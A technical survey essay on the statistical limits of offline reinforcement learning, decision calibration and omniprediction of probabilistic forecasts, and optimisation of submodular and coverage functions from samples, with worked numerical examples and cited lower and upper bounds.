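In medicine or driving, trying out new actions may be too slow or too dangerous, so the analyst has to work from existing records. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the value function of every policy is exactly linear and that the data cover all d directions of the feature space equally well. These assumptions would be more than enough for ordinary regression, but estimating the value of a single given policy can still take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, which grows exponentially with the horizon H.

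In an example with d = 200 and H = 10, each step has 100 ordinary states and one special state, and the records contain only ordinary states. The special state's feature vector is the sum of 100 perpendicular vectors, one for each ordinary state, divided by 10 to give it length 1. Under one of the two actions, the ordinary states all have the same value, so linearity makes the special state's value 100/10 = 10 times as large. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the value of a special state grows tenfold with each step back from the end.

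At the last step, an ordinary state gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that starts in the first special state will receive a total reward of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, whatever it does. The records differ only in the rewards at the last step, and distinguishing an average of 10⁻¹⁰ from 0 takes about 10²⁰ such rewards.

When least squares is applied backwards from the last step, its error grows about tenfold at every step. With a trillion samples per step, its estimate of a total reward that is either 0 or 1 would typically be off by about 10,000. An agent that could visit the first special state just once could tell which total is correct from the immediate reward, which would be either 0 or 0.9.

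Choosing a policy is difficult for the same reason. Suppose the agent can either take a certain reward of 0.5 or enter this environment. If it doesn't know whether the environment is worth 0 or 1, it loses at least 0.25 on average in one of the two cases.

Wang and colleagues identify two assumptions that remove the barrier. One is that the states and actions in the data resemble those that the policy leads to, closely enough that the amplification over all the steps stays bounded. The other, called completeness, is that for any linear guess at the next step's values, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under that guess is linear in the current features. Each backward step is then an ordinary regression with no misspecification. With good feature coverage, the required number of samples is polynomial in H, d and the inverse of the accuracy.

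The records omit the states that matter, but choosing the data better would not always help. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a similar exponential bound by Zanette that holds for every distribution of the data. In Zanette's construction, however, no distribution can cover everything the agent might reach, so the result doesn't settle what happens when the data have full coverage.

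### Data that cover every reachable state

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) assume concentrability, which means that no policy, at any step, reaches any state-action pair with more than C times its frequency in the data. They also assume that there are only two candidate value functions, which include the true one for every policy. They show that even with C = 16 and two actions, any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples to come close to the best policy, where S is the number of states.

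The bound is polynomial in the number of states S, rather than exponential in the dimension or the horizon, and the result extends to a horizon of three steps. For a billion states, S^(1/3) is only 1,000. But if 300 yes-or-no variables describe a state, there are 2³⁰⁰ states and S^(1/3) is about 10³⁰.

The difficulty arises because the data include states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. The analyst can't discard the unreachable states, because each is reachable in some other environment in the family. An agent that could run its own experiments from the recorded states would need only polynomially many samples.

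Real records usually come from people or machines following some policy, which rules out unreachable states. For such data, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of the order of

min(S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))).

If S is large enough, the exponent is the smaller of C/32 and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). C has to be about 640 for 2^(C/32) to reach a million, so the bound is weak for data with good coverage.

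Completeness also removes this barrier, and the number of samples needed is then polynomial in C, the effective horizon, the inverse of the accuracy and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. But adding a single candidate function to a class can destroy completeness, even though the addition can only help the class contain the true function. Stronger coverage conditions can make the number of samples polynomial without completeness.

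Even with a complete function class, learning can require many samples if the data cover only the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs a complete class of four functions that contains the best policy's value function, with data that cover this policy to within a factor of two. Any algorithm still needs at least on the order of min(√|S|, 1/Δ²) samples, where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. This bound is not exponential in the dimension or the horizon. At Δ = 0.1 it is at most about 100, so it is a serious obstacle only when the best two actions have nearly equal values. Pessimistic policies, which avoid decisions that the data do not support, are a common response to partial coverage.

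Misspecification does far less harm in some structured environments. In an exogenous MDP, the uncertain part of the environment, such as demand or the weather, does not depend on the agent's actions. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies an agent that never deliberately explores such an environment. Over K trajectories with horizon H, misspecification adds a term proportional to HKε to the agent's total regret, where ε measures how far the features are from completeness and the constant depends on the features. The average loss per trajectory therefore doesn't vanish with more data, but misspecification contributes to it only in proportion to Hε.

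Misspecified features and incomplete data coverage can make each other worse. Misspecification changes which states matter for the best policy, and so which states the data need to cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the interaction between the two as an open problem for models that must learn their own features.

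## Probabilistic forecasts used by many decision makers

The model in the previous sections stood in for one objective, but some models serve many users with different objectives. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that supplies hospitals with a model for skin lesions. The model uses a photograph to predict the probability of each of several diseases, and each hospital has its own treatments and its own losses from wrong decisions. A loss function ℓ(y, a) gives one user's loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The user's best response to a forecast is the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast probabilities.

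A forecast is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. More precisely, let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives for input x, and let y be a list with 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the others. The model is calibrated if

E[y | p(x) = q] = q

for every forecast q that it issues.

Suppose treating a patient costs a clinic 1 and leaving a sick patient untreated costs it 5. The clinic's best response is to treat whenever the probability of disease is above 0.2. If the forecast is calibrated, 30 per cent of the patients with a forecast of 0.3 are ill. Treating them costs 1 each and leaving them untreated costs 1.5 on average, as the clinic calculates from the forecast. The same reasoning applies to every forecast and loss function, so no user can do better on average with a different rule based on the forecast alone.

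However, a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If 30 per cent of patients are ill, a model that outputs 0.3 for everybody is calibrated. The clinic then treats everyone at a cost of 1 each, whereas a perfect forecast would reduce the average cost to 0.3.

### The cost of many outcomes

Checking calibration directly means collecting enough cases for each forecast. For one probability, cells of width 0.1 give only ten groups. For ten separate quantities between 0 and 1, cells of the same width give 10¹⁰ groups, and each needs data. (If the ten numbers are probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, they must sum to 1, which leaves 92,378 combinations of multiples of 0.1. But steps of 0.1 are far too coarse for a hundred outcomes with probabilities near 0.01.)

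Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that no test can avoid exponential growth. They consider a test that accepts calibrated models and rejects those at a distance of at least α from calibration, with a probability of at least 2/3 in each case. With k outcomes, the test needs at least

(c/α)^((k−1)/2)

samples for some constant c, once k is large enough. If c/α is 10, this is 10¹⁰ samples for 21 outcomes.

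This bound applies to testing a model that someone else supplied. In online calibration, the forecaster chooses its own forecasts. Each day it announces probabilities for d possible outcomes, then observes the outcome, which an adversary may choose in response to earlier forecasts. The forecaster is ε-calibrated if the gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies, added up over the outcomes, is on average at most ε. An algorithm that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in the 1990s achieves this after (1/ε)^Θ(d) days, which is exponential in d. Later algorithms did not improve on this exponential dependence, and some researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, conjectured that calibration with many outcomes requires exponential time.

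Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, showed that for any fixed ε, a forecaster can be calibrated within a number of days that is polynomial in d. His forecaster needs d^Õ(1/ε²) days, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The algorithm uses about ln(d)/ε² simple forecasters and picks one at random each day. Each predicts the average of past outcomes. The first averages over the whole period so far, the second restarts at regular intervals, the third restarts more often, and so on. The proof uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that lies between 0 and ln d. If one forecaster makes large errors, outcomes must differ between its intervals, so they are less uncertain within each interval than over the whole period, and the entropy at the next level is lower. Entropy can't fall by more than ln d in total, so most of the forecasters must have small errors.

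The polynomial can be enormous. If we ignore the hidden factors, ε = 0.1 gives d¹⁰⁰ days, compared with 10^d for the older algorithm. With ten outcomes, these are 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰ days, and the new bound is smaller only above about 240 outcomes. Peng's forecaster also uses only past outcomes and has no information about individual cases, so it cannot distinguish between patients.

Peng also proves that at least d^Ω(log(1/ε)) days are necessary, so the number of days can't be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, recover his upper bound with a simpler analysis and strengthen the lower bound. No algorithm can guarantee ε-calibration within

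exp(c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

days, for a small constant c. With enough outcomes, the cost must therefore be exponential in some power of 1/ε, even though it need not be exponential in d. The proof relies on the value of calibrated forecasts to decision makers. Anyone who best-responds to them soon has low swap regret, meaning that they could save little by consistently replacing one action with another. An earlier theorem shows that low swap regret takes a long time to achieve, so calibration must take a long time too. The bound is weak at ordinary accuracies. Even with c = 1 and an ε of one in a million, it gives only about 22,000 days, and only if there are at least 10¹⁴ outcomes.

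### Calibration for a given set of decisions

Most users choose among a few actions, so many errors in a forecast make no difference to them. Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration for a set L of loss functions. Let Y be the true outcome and let Ŷ be a simulated outcome, drawn from the forecast probabilities. The model is decision calibrated for L if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))]

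for every loss ℓ in L and every rule δ that is a best response under some loss in L with the same actions. The user can calculate the left side, the predicted loss, before any outcomes are known. The right side is the true loss.

A user's own best response has the lowest predicted loss. Since predicted and true losses are equal, its true loss is also no higher than that of any other rule in the comparison. If predicted and true losses differ by at most ε, its true loss is at most 2ε higher than that of any other rule. The argument is the same as for the 2e bound in the first section, but here the forecast's errors only have to cancel out on average over the cases in which a user takes the same action.

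Suppose half the patients receive a forecast of 0.3 and the other half 0.5, but 40 per cent are ill in both groups. The forecast is not calibrated. The clinic described earlier treats everyone with a forecast above 0.2, so it treats both groups. Their average forecast is 0.4, which matches the true rate, so the clinic's loss estimates are correct. A second clinic has a loss of 2.25 for each patient it treats, so it treats only patients with a forecast above 0.45. It expects an average loss of 1.875 but incurs 2.125. If it had ignored the forecast and treated nobody, its average loss would have been only 2. The model is decision calibrated for the first clinic's loss function, but not for a set that includes the second's.

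If L contains every loss function with any number of actions, decision calibration is the same as full calibration. With at most K actions, each user's rule divides the possible forecasts into K regions with flat boundaries, and the errors must average to zero within each region. Zhao and colleagues show that, because such a division has only K weights for each outcome, a number of samples polynomial in K, 1/ε and the number of outcomes is enough to check all the divisions at once.

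They also give a method for correcting a model, which repeatedly finds the division with the largest average errors and shifts the forecasts in each region to remove them. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, so the method stops after at most about K/ε² rounds. It also keeps the information in the original forecasts instead of replacing them all with a single average.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images in seven categories, with a neural network that was about 90 per cent accurate. In an example with two actions, treatment and no treatment, the true loss was generally much higher than the predicted loss before the correction and almost equal to it afterwards. With three actions and 500 random loss functions, the gap between predicted and true loss shrank within about five rounds, but the loss itself fell only slightly. On ImageNet,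 which has 1,000 categories, the benefits were smaller and overfitting was more common. Overall, the correction improved the estimates of loss much more than it improved the decisions. These estimates are averages over a population, so a hospital can't use them to promise an individual patient a low expected loss.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find the worst division in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues used gradient descent on a smoothed version of the problem, with no guarantee on the running time.

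Calibrating each outcome separately is much easier but gives weaker guarantees. For example, a model may be calibrated for cats and for dogs, yet among images with a forecast of 0.2 for each, only 20 per cent may show either animal, rather than the 40 per cent forecast, because errors on other images compensate. Gopalan and colleagues propose an intermediate condition, projected smooth calibration, which ensures that the total forecast probability for every group of labels, such as "animals", is close to a calibrated one. Checking this condition to accuracy α takes k^O(1/α) samples and steps, which is polynomial in k for any fixed α.

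### Exact and smoothed choices

The methods above assume that a user's expected loss depends only on the average outcome or, when the outcome is one of several categories, on the probability of each. But an investor who is especially averse to large losses needs to know more than the average return. A common solution is to forecast the averages of many features of the outcome, chosen so that the loss is linear in them. For some classes of loss functions, the number of features is exponentially large or infinite.

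In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask whether the number of samples needed can be independent of d, the number of quantities in the forecast. They prove that it can't if users take the exact best action. Even with two actions, checking whether a given model is decision calibrated requires on the order of √d samples.

The proof uses d equally likely forecasts. Forecast i has 1/2 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The true outcome equals the forecast, except that its first coordinate is ε higher or lower. In the first of two possible worlds, a new coin toss decides the direction every time, so the forecasts are right on average. In the second, a single coin toss for each of the d forecasts fixes that forecast's direction permanently.

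The second world is not decision calibrated. For any division of the d forecasts into two groups, some loss function makes one action best for the first group and the other best for the second. One such loss function separates the forecasts that are too low from those that are too high, so the errors no longer cancel within either group, and the decision calibration error is at least ε.

An analyst can distinguish the two worlds only after seeing the same forecast twice. With a million possible forecasts, the chance of a repeat is less than 0.5 per cent in 100 samples and about 39 per cent in 1,000. This is the birthday problem, in which the number of samples needed to see a repeat grows with the square root of the number of possible forecasts.

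The bound is small for a million quantities, but it rules out a guarantee for infinitely many. It applies to checking a given model, not to producing one, because a constant forecast of the average outcome is always calibrated. But according to Tang and colleagues, every existing correction method with a proven guarantee includes such a check.

In the proof, the user has to separate a million forecasts on the basis of tiny differences. The predicted losses of the two actions can differ by no more than about 0.001 on every forecast at once, yet the user switches completely from one to the other. Tang and colleagues therefore consider a smoothed choice, in which the user takes action a with probability proportional to

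exp(−β × predicted loss of a).

A larger β brings the choice closer to the exact best response. With β = 100, a difference of 0.001 changes the probabilities only to 0.525 and 0.475. The user then treats the two groups of forecasts almost alike, so the errors mostly cancel and the decision calibration error falls to about a twentieth of ε.

With smoothed choices, the number of samples no longer depends on the dimension. Correcting a model takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors and constants that include β and the number of actions. The price is that users sometimes take an inferior action. For A actions, this adds at most

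(ln A + 1)/β

to the expected loss. With two actions and β = 100, the extra loss is at most 0.017, but the formula for checking a model to accuracy 0.1 gives tens of billions of samples even when the other constants are 1. At β = 10 it gives only millions, and the extra loss can reach 0.17.

### Omniprediction

Decision calibration compares different ways of responding to the same forecast, so even a constant forecast can satisfy it. Omniprediction also compares these responses with rules that choose an action directly from the input x. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, study the case of two outcomes. Given a set L of loss functions and a set H of such rules, a model is an omnipredictor if, for every ℓ in L and without retraining, the best response to its forecasts has an expected loss at most ε above that of the best rule in H. If H contains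 a rule that identifies patients who need treatment, a constant forecast will usually not meet this condition.

The first omnipredictors relied on multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), this can take on the order of 1/ε³ samples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. A later omniprediction method avoided multicalibration, but its guarantee required about 1/ε¹⁰ samples. At ε = 0.01, that is 10²⁰ samples, while minimising a single loss function takes about 10⁴.

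Okoroafor and colleagues remove almost all of this difference. For a broad class that includes all bounded convex losses, their sample bound matches the one for a single loss function up to lower-order factors. They replace full calibration with a weaker condition that lets errors at different forecasts offset each other as long as they don't build up on one side of a threshold. This is enough because a user with two actions only needs to know whether the probability is above some threshold. With more than two outcomes, several properties behind such results fail, and *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) develops a different method for that case.

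An omnipredictor's guarantee covers only the losses in L and the rules in H, and it holds only on average over inputs drawn from the training distribution. All these results also assume that the user chooses an action for a given input. A chemist who searches for the molecule with the highest forecast is instead choosing the input, and calibration over the training distribution does not guarantee that the forecast for that molecule is right.

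## Conditions under which near-optimal decisions become possible

The chemist needs a reason to trust the forecast for a molecule unlike those in the training data. That reason can come from knowledge of the objective's structure, more detailed data, experiments chosen using earlier results, or a surrogate that is accurate wherever the search goes. Each can restore a guarantee that the decision is close to the best feasible one, but an analyst can check only some of them from the data.

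### Additive and unit-demand functions

A set function is additive if the value of a set is the sum of the values of its elements. Balkanski and colleagues maximise such functions without fitting a surrogate. They assume that each sample includes each element independently. For each element, they compare the average values of the samples with and without it, as in their algorithm for monotone submodular functions. For an additive function, this difference estimates the element's value. Choosing the k elements with the highest estimates gives a ratio that approaches 1 as n grows.

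Suppose there are 1,000 elements with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each sample contains each element with probability 1/2. We can estimate an element's value by subtracting the average value of the samples without it from the average value of the samples with it. With a million samples, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.02. Solving linear equations for the values would take only about 1,000 samples, but the averages remain meaningful when the function is only roughly additive.

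A function is unit-demand if a set is worth as much as its best element. As the first section noted, the best recorded set is then very probably an optimal decision, although the samples don't determine the function. With 10,000 elements and random samples of 100, the best element appears in one sample in a hundred, so the probability that none of 1,000 samples contains it is about 4 in 100,000. But an element in the middle of the ranking determines a sample's value only if the other 99 elements rank below it, which happens about once in 10³⁰ samples. The values of the lower half therefore remain unknown, and no surrogate can predict what a set of such elements is worth.

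If the objective turns out not to be unit-demand, the analyst still gets the recorded value. Wrongly assuming additivity is riskier, because a set of 100 elements may be worth much less than the sum of their separate estimates.

### Bounded curvature

Most objectives involve some overlap between elements. The curvature of a monotone submodular function limits how much value an element can lose to overlap. It is the smallest c for which

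f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ (1 − c) · f({e})

for every set S and every element e outside it. An additive function has c = 0. In the first section's example, sensors A and B each watch two rooms and share one of them. Each sensor always adds at least half of its separate value, so c is 0.5.

In *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski and colleagues assume that the analyst knows c and has uniformly random feasible sets, each with at most k elements. Their algorithm estimates how much each element adds, on average, to a random set of k − 1 elements, and puts the k elements with the highest estimates in a set S. It then returns either S or a random set, whichever has the better guaranteed value.

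The proof compares both sets with the best set S\*. To keep the steps short, suppose that R and S\* don't overlap.

1. By the definition of curvature, f(S) is at least (1 − c) times the sum of the estimates in S.
2. The estimates in S add up to at least as much as those in S\*, because S contains the highest ones.
3. By diminishing returns, the estimates in S\* add up to at least f(R ∪ S\*) − f(R).
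4. By curvature again, f(R ∪ S\*) is at least f(S\*) + (1 − c)f(R), so the sum in step 3 is at least f(S\*) − c·f(R).

Let x be the value of the random set as a fraction of the best value. The algorithm can then secure the larger of x and (1 − c)(1 − cx). The worst case for the analyst is the x that makes these two equal, and solving for it gives

(1 − c)/(1 + c − c²).

At c = 0.5 the ratio is 0.4. Simply taking the elements with the highest estimates guarantees only (1 − c)², or 0.25. With a value oracle, the best possible ratio is 1 − c/e, or about 0.82, so having only samples roughly halves the guarantee even at moderate curvature. The guarantee from samples falls to 0.09 at c = 0.9 and to zero at c = 1.

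No algorithm can do better on this distribution. For c = 0.5 and k = 1,000, the hard example has 1,000 good elements, a much larger number of bad ones, and poor elements that make up nearly everything else. The good set is worth 1,000. A random set consists almost entirely of poor elements and is worth about 400. Good and bad elements both add 0.8 to such a set, so they can't be told apart from the samples. An analyst who picks the elements with the highest estimates therefore gets mostly bad ones. These add only 0.4 each once the set has more than a few of them, so the analyst's set is also worth a little over 400.

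Balkanski and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a simplified version with 100,000 elements, of which 100 were good and 1,000 were bad. When c was 0, it did as well as the greedy algorithm with full information. Its results worsened as c rose, but it still clearly outperformed both a random set and the best recorded set, because it could separate the 1,100 useful elements from the rest. The proof uses a far less practical number of samples, n⁸, which is 10¹⁶ for a hundred elements.

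An analyst cannot determine the curvature from samples. Suppose that 100 unknown elements out of a million are valuable and k is 100. One function counts the valuable elements in a set, and another does the same but stops at 20. The first has curvature 0 and the second has curvature 1, but they differ only on sets with more than 20 valuable elements. A random feasible set contains 0.01 valuable elements on average. Choosing the 100 valuable elements is optimal for both functions, but the analyst can't tell whether that choice is worth 100 or 20.

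The algorithm uses c only to decide between S and the random set. An analyst who doesn't know c can toss a coin between them and keep at least half of the guarantee, though without knowing how large the guarantee is. With a value oracle, the analyst can compute c exactly for a submodular function from 2n + 1 queries, which give the value of each element alone, of the full set, and of the full set without each element in turn. Otherwise, the analyst has to work out c from knowledge of the problem. In a coverage problem, c is the largest share of any element's items that other elements also cover, so a single redundant element raises c to 1.

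### Accuracy on every set

Balkanski and colleagues call a function recoverable if polynomially many samples are enough to learn it on every set to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n². With n = 1,000 elements, the error can be at most one in a million. They prove that running the greedy algorithm on the learned function gives an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e − o(1) for any monotone submodular objective. The standard is this strict because, as an earlier section showed, errors as small as n^(−1/2+β) can make a good decision impossible to find. Errors of 1/n² reduce the value the greedy algorithm achieves by only a fraction of order k/n², which vanishes as n grows.

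Additive functions meet this standard if samples include elements independently and the smallest element value is not too small compared with the largest. Submodular functions that depend on only a fixed number of elements also meet it. If only ten elements matter, they have 1,024 possible combinations, and when each element has an even chance of inclusion, 20,000 samples will almost certainly contain every combination. The analyst can then identify the ten elements and look up the value of any set.

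Coverage functions as a class are not recoverable on any distribution. If they were, the greedy algorithm would maximise them from samples, which the coverage theorem rules out. Recoverability is not necessary for a good decision, however, because good decisions are possible for unit-demand functions even though they are not recoverable.

As the first section showed, a model that does well on a test set may still be inaccurate on some sets. In practice, we can be confident that an objective is recoverable only if we know it belongs to a simple class.

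### Data that show what each set covers

Chen and colleagues leave the coverage function unrestricted and ask for richer data. Each sample lists the items that the set covers instead of giving only their number. As mentioned earlier, this allows a ratio of 1/2 with unlimited computing, or about 0.32 in polynomial time, under three conditions on the sampling distribution:

- Every sampled set is feasible, with at most k elements.
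- Every element appears with a probability of at least one over some fixed power of n.
- The elements are negatively correlated, which roughly means that the presence of one never makes the presence of others more likely.

Uniformly random sets of exactly k elements satisfy all three, as do uniformly random sets of at most k.

The algorithm estimates what an element covers by taking the items that appear in every sample containing that element. This estimate includes every item the element covers, but it may also include items that other elements in those samples happened to cover each time.

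Suppose an item appears in 90 per cent of all samples, and element u doesn't cover it. By negative correlation, the item appears in at most 90 per cent of the samples that contain u. After 200 such samples, the chance that it has appeared in all of them is less than one in a billion, so the mistake almost certainly disappears. If the item appears in 99.9999 per cent of samples, the mistake will probably remain, but almost any single sample will cover the item.

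The algorithm therefore considers two sets. T₁ is simply the first sample. T₂ is the set that a standard algorithm with ratio α chooses using the estimated coverage. Any items that the estimates wrongly credit to T₂ are, with high probability, items that T₁ covers. This gives

f(T₁) + f(T₂) ≥ α · f(S\*),

where S\* is the best set. A coin toss between the two sets is therefore worth at least α/2 of the best value on average. For 1,000 elements, 1,000 items, random sets of 50 and a failure probability of 0.1, the proof asks for about 14 million samples.

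For some distributions, 1/2 is the best possible ratio. Suppose a decision chooses k = 101 elements, and every sample contains the same 100 elements plus one other at random. One of the 100 covers 100 items and the other 99 cover nothing, while each element outside the group covers one item of its own. Because the 100 always appear together, no one can tell from the samples which of them is valuable. The best decision chooses that element and 100 outsiders, covering 200 items. A group member chosen without this knowledge covers one item on average, the same as an outsider, so any choice based on the samples covers 101 items on average, about half of the best.

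When the samples are uniformly random sets of k elements, Chen and colleagues improve the ratio from α/2 to α − ε, if k is neither too small nor more than half of n. They reserve a fraction ε/2 of the budget for random elements, which are enough to cover the items for which the estimates are wrong. The number of samples is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the bound contains a factor of (2m/ε)^(8/ε), where m is the number of items. With 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 10³⁴⁴.

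Chen and colleagues prove that if any one of the three conditions is dropped, some distributions allow no constant ratio. To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose that 100,000 elements form 1,000 groups of 100. Every element of one unknown group covers everything, and the rest cover nothing. Almost every random sample of 30,000 elements includes members of every group and so covers everything. An analyst who may choose ten elements therefore has at most a one per cent chance of including one from the right group. The second condition is necessary because samples give no information about elements that never appear in them.

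Without negative correlation, samples can fail to show which elements are valuable. Suppose k is 10 and the elements come in bundles of ten that always appear together. In each bundle, one element covers everything that the bundle covers, but the samples can't show which. The best decision takes the valuable element from each of ten bundles. An analyst who has to guess will, on average, find one of these ten elements and get a tenth of the best value.

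These conditions concern the sampling distribution, so an analyst who designed the sampling knows whether they hold. An analyst working from existing records can easily check the size of each set and the frequency of each element. Negative correlation is harder to check because its definition covers every pair of disjoint groups of elements, and there are exponentially many pairs. Qian and colleagues object that in practice the data often contain only values, with no record of what each set covered.

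### Data chosen in rounds

The coverage theorem doesn't apply to an analyst who can use earlier answers to choose later queries. The number of rounds of queries matters if each query is a slow experiment but many can run in parallel. The greedy algorithm chooses one element per round, so it needs k rounds to choose k elements.

The coverage example from the second section needs only two rounds of queries, using the same method as the submodular minimisation example. The first round queries single elements, which reveals the masks because they are worth only about 0.01 each and the other elements are worth 2. The second round removes elements from the set of all unmasked elements. Removing a good element lowers the value by 1, while removing a bad one changes almost nothing. The first round takes ten billion queries and the second takes a million.

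Other monotone submodular functions take more rounds. In *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) prove that about log n rounds, up to smaller factors, are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal value under a size constraint. For a million elements, log₂ n is about 20, whereas the greedy algorithm takes 10,000 rounds to choose k = 10,000 of them.

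Their method guarantees a ratio close to 1/3, well below the greedy algorithm's 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. It did better than its guarantee in experiments, and Balkanski and Singer (2018) offer an explanation in *Approximation Guarantees for Adaptive Sampling*. Under mild conditions on the function's curvature, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 1/2, and it approaches 1 as the function becomes more homogeneous.

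Ene and Nguyễn (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, remove the gap without any such conditions. They reach 1 − 1/e − ε in O(ln(n)/ε²) rounds. With a million elements and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400 rounds, ignoring constant factors, so the method saves rounds only when k is larger than that. The number of queries is nearly proportional to n.

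The number of rounds must depend somewhat on ε. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) proves that r rounds can't guarantee more than 1 − 1/e minus a term of order 1/r, for any r below a third of log₂ n. It also extends the construction to r as large as a power of n.

An analyst always knows whether adaptive queries are possible, so this condition needs no statistical check. The guarantees still assume a submodular objective and exact answers. If the analyst queries a learned model instead of the world, the errors discussed earlier occur again, however many rounds of queries there are.

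### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

A greedy search for ten elements out of 1,000 evaluates 9,955 sets. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and the surrogate's errors on sets that the search never evaluates have no effect on its choice. Qian and colleagues build a new condition on this observation, which they call algorithm-dependent learnability. Let A be an optimisation algorithm. A class of functions is learnable with respect to A if, with high probability, polynomially many samples yield a surrogate g such that

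(1 − β)f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ (1 + β)f(x)

at every x that A evaluates when it runs on g. Recoverability asks for this at every x, with β = 1/n².

They prove that the condition is sufficient for three algorithms. The first is the greedy algorithm for a monotone submodular function f with f(∅) = 0. Let X_i be the set after i steps on the surrogate and let X\* be the best set of at most k elements. By monotonicity and diminishing returns,

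f(X\*) − f(X_i) ≤ Σ [f(X_i ∪ {v}) − f(X_i)],

where the sum runs over the elements v of X\* that are not yet in X_i. The algorithm evaluates X_i ∪ {v} for each of these elements before it chooses X_{i+1}, so

f(X_i ∪ {v}) ≤ g(X_i ∪ {v})/(1 − β) ≤ g(X_{i+1})/(1 − β) ≤ f(X_{i+1}) · (1 + β)/(1 − β).

The first and last inequalities follow from the surrogate's accuracy at the sets in question. The middle one holds because the algorithm chose the set with the highest predicted value. Now write ρ for (1 − β)/(1 + β). Since the sum has at most k terms, rearranging gives

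f(X_{i+1}) ≥ ρ · [(1 − 1/k) · f(X_i) + f(X\*)/k].

Without errors, ρ is 1, and each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. If k is 10 and the best set is worth 100, the algorithm guarantees a value of at least 10 after one step, 19 after two and 65 after ten. With errors of 10 per cent, ρ is about 0.82, the guaranteed values fall to 8.2, 14.2 and 29.6, and further steps would never raise the guarantee above about 31. The errors do so much harm because they are proportional to the value of the whole set chosen so far, and they soon exceed the gain from one more element.

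Applying the inequality k times gives the ratio

[(ρ/k) / (1 − ρ(1 − 1/k))] · [1 − ρᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ].

| Error β | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The errors must therefore be small compared with 1/k, as in Horel and Singer's analysis of the greedy algorithm, although the new formula gives a somewhat higher ratio. At k = 50 and an error of 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.43, compared with 0.31 in their analysis. Qian and colleagues also cover objectives that are only approximately submodular, for which the ratio is lower.

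The second algorithm is local search for a nonnegative submodular function whose value may fall as elements are added, with no constraint on the size of the set. It adds or removes one element at a time until no change helps noticeably, then returns the resulting set or its complement. With no errors, its ratio is close to 1/3. A random set achieves 1/4 without any data, so the possible gain is small. According to the theorem's formula, local search beats the random set only if β is below about 1/(4n), which is 0.25% for 100 elements.

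The third algorithm is projected gradient descent, which minimises a convex function by repeatedly moving downhill and returning to the feasible region whenever a step leaves it. Its path depends on gradients, so the condition limits the error in the gradient to ζ at every point where the algorithm computes one. If the true gradient never exceeds G in length, the region has diameter D and the algorithm takes T steps, the loss is at most

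(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second remains. It arises because an error of ζ in the gradient can cause an error of up to ζD in the estimated progress towards a minimiser at most D away. The proof requires the true function to be convex, but not the surrogate.

A surrogate with small errors in value may still have large errors in its gradient. In Singer and Vondrák's cube example, the surrogate is within a few per cent of the true function but is flat almost everywhere the algorithm evaluates it. The true gradient has length 1/√n, so the gradient error ζ is also 1/√n. The cube's diameter D is √n, so ζD is 1. This equals the function's whole range, so the guarantee is trivial.

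An obvious objection to algorithm-dependent learnability is that all three theorems assume accuracy rather than derive it from data, and samples may not provide it. For coverage functions, the assumption must fail whenever it would imply a constant ratio, because the coverage theorem rules out such a ratio on every distribution. In the small coverage example, if the learner guesses the wrong part, the greedy algorithm immediately picks the sets whose values the surrogate overestimates.

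The condition is also hard to check, because the path depends on the surrogate and usually passes through sets that are not in the data. An analyst who can run new experiments could evaluate every set on the path, but running the greedy algorithm on the true objective would take about as many queries. With a surrogate, though, the whole path is known in advance, so all the experiments can run in one round instead of k.

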